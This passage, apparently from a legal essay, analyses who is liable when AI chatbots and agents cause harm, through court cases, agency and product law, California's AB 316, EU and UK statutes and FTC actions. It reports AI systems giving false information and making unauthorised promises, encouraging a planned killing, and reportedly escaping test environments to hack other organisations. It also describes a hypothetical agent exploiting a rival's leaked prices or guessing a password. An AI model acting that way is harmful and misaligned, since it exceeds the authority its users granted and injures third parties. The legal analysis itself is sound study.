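The best-known application is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site stated the actual policy, which did not allow bereavement claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline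 argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In February 2024 the tribunal called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The sum was small and the decision does not bind other courts, but any company that wanted to avoid responsibility because its software acted autonomously would have to make the argument the tribunal rejected. California has since barred a similar defence by statute, in AB 316.

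A Chinese court reached the opposite result from the same starting point. In a case reported in January 2026, a man asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company that ran it there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration of its own. It also refused to treat the promise as the company's, since the company had never shown any intention to be bound by such a promise. The court dismissed the claim after finding that the company had not been careless, because it had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

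Neither chatbot counted as a person, but Air Canada had to pay and the Chinese company did not, probably because the companies had given their chatbots different tasks. Air Canada put its chatbot on the website to answer questions about flying with the airline, and Moffatt spent money because of its answer. Nobody had given the Chinese chatbot the job of offering compensation, and the user could hardly have thought otherwise. A court can therefore treat software as its owner's instrument without binding the owner to every sentence it produces. On the same reasoning, a court would probably hold the baker to her agent's flour contract but not to a promise to buy the mill.

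An instrument has no knowledge, which is a problem when the law depends on what a party knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* in 2020. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that B2C2's director had written. If the program had too little market data to calculate a price, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off the data, and the program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, around 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

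Quoine replied that the buyers had made a mistake about the price. In Singapore, as in England, such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. But the trades were between programs, and no human at B2C2 had been watching. The majority decided that what mattered was what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and not to exploit anybody's error, so the contracts stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he had no doubt that the trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

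The majority's method suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input. The trial judge had said that such programs "have no mind of their own", and left open how the law should treat machines for which that was less true. In the baker's case, examining the programmer's state of mind would reveal little, because whoever programmed her agent knew nothing about the rival, the mill or the price list. Mance's question could still be answered, because it concerns what a reasonable person would have thought of the deal rather than what somebody had in mind months earlier.

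### Careless choice and careless supervision

A person can also be liable for her own negligence in using a machine. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm, and it applies whether the machine is a person, an agent or an ordinary tool.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds a useful model in the rules for human agents. Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for harm caused by negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for everyone who designs, deploys or supervises an AI agent. It would cover a baker who chose a service with a bad record or never checked its offers, and a deployer that skipped its tests.

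Kolt proposes dividing liability among them according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Relevant evidence would include access to safety tests and the power to change the agent's design. The first criterion follows the usual logic of negligence. The second is about who can afford to pay, and it would point to the developer in nearly every case, even when the baker had been reckless and the developer careful.

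Negligence normally covers only harm that somebody could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is unpredictable. The doubt is understandable, but holding careful people liable for harm they could not foresee would be strict liability, and it would be better to adopt that openly. Courts also have some freedom within the existing rule, because harm is easier to call foreseeable when it is described more broadly.

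Human agents with special skills must meet a higher standard of care, and Kolt points out that the same rule would hold an AI agent built for a particular trade to a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same work. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with less money for safety. That would depend on whether a developer could escape the higher standard by calling its product general. A court could prevent this by looking at the work the company actually sold the agent to do.

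### Defective products

A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product. US law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if its design is unreasonably dangerous, and an information defect if it lacks adequate warnings or instructions. To decide whether a design is defective, some courts ask what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product. Others weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, and usually require the injured person to show that a safer design was available.

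An injured person does not always have to identify the defect. A jury may infer one from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily happen only when something is defective. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Vladeck's main example is a series of accidents in which Toyota cars allegedly accelerated by themselves. Engineers never isolated the cause, but Toyota had received more than 60,000 complaints, and an Oklahoma jury inferred that the car was more likely at fault than the driver and awarded $3 million.

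The inference can also fail. After a military cargo plane crashed on autopilot, the plaintiffs in *Ferguson v. Bombardier* produced some evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. The court found it equally credible that the crew had loaded the plane badly and a gust of wind had brought it down. That theory fitted the flight recorder's data, and the court rejected the claim against the autopilot's maker.

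*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court can divide responsibility between a machine's user and its maker. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

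In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The jury could find Tesla partly at fault despite McGee's obvious carelessness because Tesla was accused of making that carelessness more likely and more dangerous. But Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required constant human attention, so the case leaves open how courts would assign fault when a machine's user has no duty to watch it.

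Product law would help the rival bakery less than it helped the Benavides family, because it mainly covers injury and property damage, and the rival lost only money. In many legal systems, the rival would need another claim, such as misuse of confidential information. The Chinese court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the plaintiff there had to prove fault.

### Employers, employees and frolics

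The remaining route, vicarious liability, seems well suited to AI agents because it covers wrongs that the principal neither committed nor foresaw, but it makes an employer liable only for wrongs within the *scope of employment*. An English judge drew the classic boundary in 1834, in *Joel v. Morison*, after a servant driving his master's cart had knocked down a pedestrian. The master was liable if the servant had taken a detour while on his master's business, even without the master's approval, but not if the servant was "on a frolic of his own".

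Under the *Restatement*, an act falls outside the scope of employment when the employee is pursuing an independent course of conduct and does not intend to serve the employer at all. An employee who uses improper methods to get his employer a better deal is therefore not on a frolic. If a human buyer on the baker's staff had exploited the rival's price list to save the baker money, the baker would probably have been liable.

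Her AI agent did the same thing for the same purpose. But US agency law requires both principal and agent to be persons, able to hold rights and duties. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that companies meet this test but animals and computer programs do not, even though the *Restatement*'s commentary recognises that animals have purposes and desires. The relationship also requires the agent's consent, and *AI Agents are not ready* adds that the principal must keep a right of control.

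The drafters based their exclusion of programs on a single article from 2000, which argued that a program owes no duties, has no will, cannot be sued and has no interests. Powell objects that the article described software that merely followed its programming, and he would accept autonomous systems as persons under agency law. Kolt notes that the drafters cited none of the scholars who disagreed, and that they added the words "at present", which leave room for change. But better technology affects only one of the article's four reasons, the absence of a will. An agent that plans well still owes no duties and cannot be sued unless the law changes.

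A legal system can hold an employer liable for the acts of an agent that is not a legal person. Roman slaves were not legal persons, but their masters could be liable for business the slaves conducted. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, recount that a master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered. If the slave was only managing a fund his master had entrusted to him, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, defends an analogy between AI systems and servants, though she acknowledges that the principal can be hard to identify when there may be several.

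An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. To apply this rule to a baker whose AI agent makes purchases for her, a court would first have to decide what counts as a wrong by software. It could compare the agent with a careful human buyer or with other purchasing software, and these comparisons might give different answers. Without a standard, the baker would be liable either for every loss her agent caused or for none.

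The question of personhood did not arise in *Mobley v. Workday* because the alleged agent was a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. US discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in California, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

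Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer might use to sort applicants by the employer's criteria. The spreadsheet maker would not be an agent, because the employer would still be making the decisions. On this reasoning, a vendor is easier to hold liable when its software makes more of the decisions, which is the reverse of what one would expect from the argument for a responsibility gap. But the reasoning depends on statutes that mention agents and on the vendor having taken over a recognisable part of an employer's work.

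A vendor can also resemble a principal more than an agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Christina Lee's concept of "shadow principals", developers who keep influencing an AI agent after someone else starts using it. Lee argues that they fit none of agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. If the developer had trained the baker's agent to pursue savings aggressively, the developer would have influenced the negotiations with the mill without being a party to them.

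### A machine that is nobody's agent

Vladeck argued in 2014 that sufficiently autonomous machines would fall outside agency law altogether. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which controls a spaceship under the astronauts' nominal command and kills most of them. An agent who defies his principal's instructions and pursues his own ends is no longer acting as an agent. Vladeck argues that HAL therefore became the agent of "no one" when it decided to kill the crew. If the fault lay in HAL's design or programming, its makers would be liable under existing law. Vladeck is interested in the case where the design and programming were not at fault, and HAL's conduct was an unforeseen result of giving a machine the ability to think.

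Vladeck imagines a self-driving car whose designers have instructed it to avoid hitting a human above all else. A woman darts into the road. The car could swerve into a brick wall, which its passengers would survive, or brake as hard as possible. Instead, it brakes gently and hits her. He thinks she might recover no damages. The car's mechanical parts worked, so there is no manufacturing defect. Jurors have no settled expectations about such a situation. Proving that a better design existed would take expensive experts, and the jury might still find gentle braking sensible, since it protected the passengers and avoided a collision with the car behind.

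For accidents like this he proposes strict liability that does not depend on a defect. He argues that the victim did nothing wrong, the makers can spread the cost through their prices, and everyone avoids the expense of a trial over a fault that no one can find. He also argues that a predictable rule would be better for innovation. He would hold all the companies that worked on the car jointly liable as a "common enterprise", without requiring proof of what each did, because the faulty component may come from any of several suppliers. An alternative would be to make the car a legal person and require it to carry insurance.

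The proposal for compensation is stronger than Vladeck's argument that an agency relationship weakens or ends once a machine decides for itself what to do. Human agents decide for themselves all the time, and the *Restatement* observes that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Whether an act is a frolic depends on its purpose. Even HAL is a doubtful example, because he tells the surviving astronaut that switching him off would jeopardise the mission. It is clearer still that the baker's agent was not on a frolic, because it was doing her business throughout.

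The hypothetical car may not escape product law either. Under the definition Vladeck quotes, a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if everybody took all possible care. A car that ignores its most important instruction seems to fit that definition, unless "design" means only the hardware. Vladeck concedes that accidents nobody can trace to a defect may never happen. His argument shows at most that an injured person could lose in court, not that the machine's independence would be the reason. She might lose only because the proof was too complicated and expensive.

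### Where agency law fits AI agents badly

Kolt more cautiously uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when one party acts for another, without asking whether AI agents are agents in law. The comparison works well for instructions. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't say what it may sell, to whom, or how. A human agent must interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification, and it makes sense to design AI agents to do the same.

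The comparison with human agents works less well for the ways principals control them. Commissions and the threat of dismissal influence people because people want money. An AI agent pursues the goals its training gave it, and a developer who trained it to care about its own wealth would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Fines and disgrace have no obvious effect on it either. Users can supervise AI agents, but they often use them because the agents work faster than any person could or do things the user can't, which also makes those agents the hardest to check.

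The most serious misfit concerns control. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that, because principals' liability for their agents' wrongs depends on how much control they exercise, a principal could reduce it by exercising less. The same rule protects a customer who hires an independent contractor, which is reasonable because the contractor is a person who can be careful, buy insurance and pay damages. An AI agent can do none of this on its own account. If the baker escaped liability by setting her agent to the observer level, the rival would lose its claim against her because she had chosen to stop watching, and it would have no contractor to sue instead.

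This is a good reason not to apply the rules for human agents to software unchanged, but it doesn't mean companies will generally escape liability. Under the other legal routes, a lack of control doesn't protect them in the same way. A company can be liable in negligence for failing to supervise, and a manufacturer remains liable for a defect after the product has left the factory.

### Few rulings on highly autonomous systems

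In the cases described so far, the injured person always had somebody to sue. This is only limited evidence against a liability gap, because the machines had little freedom. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question, B2C2's program applied a formula, and Workday's software allegedly screened applicants for a job that an employer had defined. None of them pursued an open-ended goal through many steps and found a method that its principal had never considered, as the baker's agent did.

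The rulings also differ in weight. Judge Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Juries, including the one in Miami, do not publish their reasoning. *Quoine* came from Singapore's highest court, but it concerned a type of program that the trial judge had expressly distinguished from more advanced AI.

Many other disputes never reach a ruling. Toyota paid $1.3 billion to settle car owners' claims for economic loss, and after the Oklahoma verdict it moved to settle about 400 pending injury cases. Vladeck suspects that Toyota feared the cost of trying each case more than it feared losing. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, Uber settled with members of her family that month, and no court decided whether the company was liable for a car that was driving itself. A settlement may compensate the victim well, but it sets no precedent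 for later courts. Companies also have a reason to settle the cases most likely to produce a ruling against them, so the published decisions are not a representative sample of what autonomous machines have done.

### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law has fewer ways to hold a defendant responsible. It usually requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which for the most serious offences must be intent. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver of the car that killed Herzberg, had been looking away from the road. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. They could charge Vasquez because the law punishes some kinds of carelessness and her job was to watch the road.

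Breaking into a computer is different because the crime depends on the offender's state of mind. The main US statute applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the British offence requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. Suppose that the rival's price list had been behind a password and the baker's agent had guessed it. The agent is not a person and has no mind in the legal sense. The baker wanted cheaper flour and did not know that a password was involved. The deployer and the developer did not know that the rival existed. Somebody who guessed the password by hand would have committed a crime, but here no person both performed the act and had the required intent.

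Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments, reached the open internet and breached other organisations without human instructions.

A principal who intends a crime doesn't escape guilt by using an AI agent to commit it. Under the *innocent agent* principle, an adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft as if he had taken the goods himself, and a user who orders an agent to break into a computer is in much the same position. But the principle only assigns responsibility to a guilty person who used the agent, so it doesn't apply when there is no such person.

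Krook extends the problem to crimes in the physical world. AI agents can now hire people through online platforms, and in February 2026 one advertised for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. An agent could also divide a burglary into errands that each look innocent and hire people to run them. Those people would lack intent if they did not know the purpose of the errands. The user would also lack intent if she had given the agent a lawful goal and it had planned the burglary by itself.

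Krook also considers AI systems that encourage crime. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. It called the plan "very wise". Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, and the judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. Krook thinks that a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. English courts require very little encouragement. In one judicial example, it is enough for a husband to reply "oh goody" when another man says he will kill the husband's wife. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and the judge reached no conclusion about the chatbot's guilt. The gap in this case was limited because Chail himself could be convicted.

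Scholars have proposed two kinds of remedy. One, proposed by Krook, is to change the offences. People who knowingly bypass an AI agent's safeguards would commit a crime of intent, while users and the people that agents hire would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Krook also considers reckless users, who see a serious risk and take it anyway. A recklessness offence fits the principles of criminal law well, and it would cover a baker who knew that her agent guessed passwords and let it continue. Strict liability is harder to defend. It may be acceptable when the penalty is a modest fine, but with more serious penalties, courts would be punishing people who had done nothing blameworthy just so that someone was convicted.

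Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, *operational agency*, would keep the existing offences but change the evidence courts consider. After a harm, a court would examine three features of the AI system: how it pursued its goals, as a stand-in for intent; how it predicted consequences, as a stand-in for foresight; and what safeguards it had, as a stand-in for the standard of care. A diagram of causes, the *operational agency graph*, would then connect these features to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them. The court would use the system's behaviour only to find out what people had done, and the system would not become a legal person.

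They illustrate the need with a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates a team of agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, did not know about the copying, and had no practical way to supervise it. The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses.

Operational agency could help a great deal with such a case if there is evidence to find. Logs might show that the developer had rewarded the system for complete reports, had seen it copy protected material in tests and had released it without a safeguard, which would be strong evidence of recklessness. It is much less clear how the system's pursuit of a goal could stand in for a human's intent. The copying agents may have acted very purposefully, but that does not show whether the user wanted protected material or even knew the agents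 existed. If the court must still find intent in a human being, the analysis will sometimes end in an acquittal, but dropping that requirement would mean convicting the user of an intent she never had.

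## Laws and regulators that assign responsibility

Courts decide who is responsible for harm an AI system has caused, mostly by applying rules older than the technology. Legislatures can assign responsibility before harm occurs, and several recent measures do so by removing a defense, easing the burden of proof or naming the responsible party. Regulators have also begun to test how far their existing powers extend.

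### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it would cover the baker, the deployer and the developer. None of them may argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

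The ban was a precaution, as the Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with the argument. Its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), cited Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the ban too widely and exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Subsection (c) of the final version addresses this worry by allowing defendants to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to show that another person or company was at fault.

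Suppose the baker, her rival and the mill are all in California, and the rival sues her for the €40,000. She can't argue in her defense that the agent caused the loss by choosing to use the price list. But the rival must still prove every element of a legal claim. For negligence, it would have to show that the baker was careless, that the loss was foreseeable and that she owed the rival a duty of care. The duty would be hard to prove, because American courts are reluctant to make people protect others from purely financial loss. For misuse of a trade secret, the rival would have to show that she knew, or had reason to know, that her agent was using one.

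A baker would probably win this lawsuit if she had chosen a well-tested agent and checked its offers. She might lose if she had read that such agents exploit leaked documents and then let hers run unwatched. AB 316 does not create strict liability, which would make her pay in either case.

Subsection (c) also allows the baker to blame the deployer, and the deployer to blame the developer. In California, defendants whose fault contributed to the same financial loss are generally each liable for all of it, so the rival would not necessarily have to collect a fraction from each. But if all three were careful, the rival would get nothing.

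The hardest question about the statute is how far a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the AI's behaviour. In May 2025, before the bill contained subsection (c), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) suggested that the bill could matter in cases where no owner wanted the AI's action and no human design choice explained it. The analysis quoted a prediction that defendants would claim their AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The enacted law expressly leaves that contention open. The baker may therefore argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did, though not that it acted by itself, and the same logs could be evidence for either argument.

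Courts will probably read AB 316's ban as a rule about causation. A deliberate act by another person sometimes breaks the legal connection between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, but on this reading an AI system's choice would not. The rule therefore helps the rival only if somebody was careless.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, give the foreseeability argument little weight. Published incidents have shown every deployer that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. The legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They conclude that no responsible director could deploy such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. Their argument is convincing against a deployer that took neither precaution, but weaker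 against one that took both, since that deployer may have dealt reasonably with a risk it foresaw.

AB 316's ban also applies only when there is a defendant, so it doesn't help the rival if they can't find out who set up the agent or if the bakery no longer exists.

### Products that keep learning

European law goes further in one respect, because it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The original 1985 rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them and expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. As DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes, the directive's introductory recitals treat a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier is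 not acting commercially.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the new rules into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person could only ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

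If the rival bakery is a company, it cannot claim under the directive, because only human beings can. A sole trader's claim would also fail, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not higher flour costs. Suppose instead that the baker's agent learns over several months that flour is cheaper from mills that also process peanuts. It orders from one without mentioning the peanuts, and a customer with an allergy ends up in hospital. The bakery may be liable for the bread. If the customer also sues the deployer, which sold the purchasing software, she must show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

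Under the old rules, the deployer could have replied that its software had no such fault on the day of the sale. Under the directive, the court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale, and the manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise later from software within its control. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive therefore counts what a machine learns after leaving the factory as part of what its maker sold, whereas Matthias considered it a reason to release the maker from responsibility.

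The customer will know almost nothing about how the agent works, but if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the deployer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the deployer refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The deployer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions would not help a claimant whose explanation is only as credible as the other side's, as in the American case about the crashed cargo plane.

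A manufacturer can still raise unforeseeability as a defence. It is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may, within limits, abolish this defence. The deployer might argue that no test could have revealed the agent's later preference for mills that handle peanuts. A court would then have to reconcile the defence with the recital about unexpected behaviour. The deployer's argument seems likely to fail, because the defence depends on what the most advanced knowledge could reveal, not on what the deployer knew, and agents are already known to find unwelcome ways to save money.

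The directive also partly addresses manufacturers that are hard to reach. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's representative, and sometimes to a seller or online platform that fails to name its supplier within a month. If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may compensate victims from a special scheme, but they don't have to. These substitutes all depend on a commercial supply chain, so there is no importer to turn to when somebody downloads a free model and runs it under a false name.

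### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered losses like the rival's. Companies as well as people could have claimed for any kind of damage that national law recognises. Claimants would still have had to prove fault. But if they showed that a defendant had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could in many cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk.

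The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Critics had called the proposal premature because the new product rules and the EU's AI Act had not yet taken full effect. The withdrawal leaves claims for purely financial losses, losses to companies and discrimination, as well as most claims against an AI system's users, to the separate laws of the 27 member states.

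The rival has lost less than one might expect. A presumption about causation would have helped if the baker or the deployer had been careless and the rival could not trace the effect through the agent's decisions. It would not have helped against a careful baker, because the rival would have had no fault to point to. The disclosure rule would not have applied either, because an agent that buys flour is hardly a high-risk system.

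### Naming the responsible party in advance

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for a car, as its *authorised self-driving entity*, before the government may authorise the car to drive itself on the road. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally without anyone watching. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

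Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat becomes the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, she is not criminally liable for how it drives, even if it runs a red light. She must take over if the car alerts her to do so with enough notice, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. *Benavides v. Tesla* left open what happens when a machine's user has no duty to watch it, and the Act answers that question for criminal law.

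When a car drives itself carelessly, nobody is guilty of careless driving, not even the company. The authorities can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and withholding safety information from them is a crime. An Act of 2018 makes the car's insurer pay victims of accidents the car causes while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. Parliament thus provided for prevention and compensation but did not replace the driver as the person to blame. Danaher would expect the public to resent this after a bad crash. The government planned to have the whole scheme operating in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience to judge it by.

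The Act is unusually thorough in keeping a principal responsible for a machine. The company is responsible whether or not it foresaw a particular manoeuvre. Its identity is known and its finances are checked before the first journey. If the company collapses, the government can withdraw the authorisation. Extending this to AI agents in general would be difficult. Cars have number plates, use public roads, and can be compared with a century of human driving. The baker's agent may buy flour, which requires no licence, and draft an employment contract on the same day.

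For contracts, a simpler rule may be enough. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a state enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed what an automated system did. The parties may agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The baker would therefore be bound by the order her agent placed with the mill, whether or not she expected it.

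Under an exception in the model law, the other party can't rely on an action by the agent that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If the agent ordered 4,000 tonnes of flour for a village bakery, the mill probably could not hold the baker to the order. This test is closer to the question Jonathan Mance asked in *Quoine v. B2C2* than to the majority's question of what the programmer had in mind.

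The model law's attribution rule applies only between the parties to a contract. The rival has no contract with the baker, so the rule gives it no claim to the €40,000. The rule is also written for systems that a person is using, and nobody is using this one once the bakery has closed.

### The Federal Trade Commission on "rogue" AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, has approached responsibility for AI agents without a new statute. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, after AI agents developed by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he was chairman. He said companies had blamed incidents on systems they could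 no longer control, but audit trails then showed that those systems had followed their instructions. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that he also suggested developers should be liable when they instruct agents in security tests that end in a hack.

Within a week the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported a spokesperson's confirmation on 30 September. The Milwaukee Sun described the investigation as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The newspaper also reported that the FTC planned to demand information and testimony from executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that had examined some of the incidents for both companies. Anthropic had meanwhile warned in the prospectus for its stock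 market launch that agentic AI carries significant and unpredictable legal risks.

Ferguson's comparison with a tool works well when the instruction covers the act. If a developer tells an agent to attack a test system and it attacks a real one, the instruction explains most of what happened. The baker told her agent to reduce a bill, but she did not tell it to use her rival's prices. An audit trail could show who gave the agent access to the file and who switched off the checks. That would be valuable evidence of negligence, but not evidence that she told the agent to use the prices.

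Ferguson's remarks are not law either. Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs them, and that Ferguson's earlier position was narrower. In September 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing software could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company selling a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law with it. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

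Together these positions suggest that the FTC will look for broken promises and known dangers. If the baker's deployer had advertised that its agents never use confidential documents, the agency could call that deceptive. Zweifel-Keegan adds in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency could enforce the voluntary commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House in September 2026. A deployer that promised nothing and knew of no danger would face much less risk of enforcement. Private parties can't sue under the FTC's statute, so the rival might get nothing even if the FTC won its case.

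Blycha and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. These allegations concern the company's own conduct, so the state can make its case without treating the models' acts as OpenAI's. If OpenAI argued that its models had acted by themselves, the state would presumably invoke AB 316, and the court might have to distinguish that argument from a permitted one about foreseeability.

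### Tying every agent to a registered principal

Most of these measures deal with a principal who can be found but lacked foresight or control. They do much less about one who is unknown or gone:

| Measure | The principal could not foresee the act | The principal could not stop the act | The principal is unknown | The principal no longer exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Bars "the AI did it", but not "nobody could have foreseen it" | Bars "the AI did it", but not a defence of reasonable care | No help | No help |
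| EU product directive | Manufacturer liable without fault, unless nobody could have discovered the defect | Manufacturer liable for defects from software it still controls | Importer, seller or platform may answer instead | States may compensate victims |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Company responsible for how the car drives | Company responsible for how the car drives | Company named in advance | Government can withdraw the authorisation |
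| UNCITRAL model law | User bound, except by surprises the other party should have noticed | User bound, with the same exception | No help | No help |
| FTC enforcement | Reaches broken promises and known dangers | Reaches broken promises and known dangers | Can demand records from known companies | Little help |

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry to fill these gaps. Existing technical standards let AI agents identify themselves to each other and connect to tools, and products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manage their identities inside a company. These systems can prove that an agent exists and that somebody gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority had the right to do so. Blycha and colleagues call this the *legal attribution gap*.

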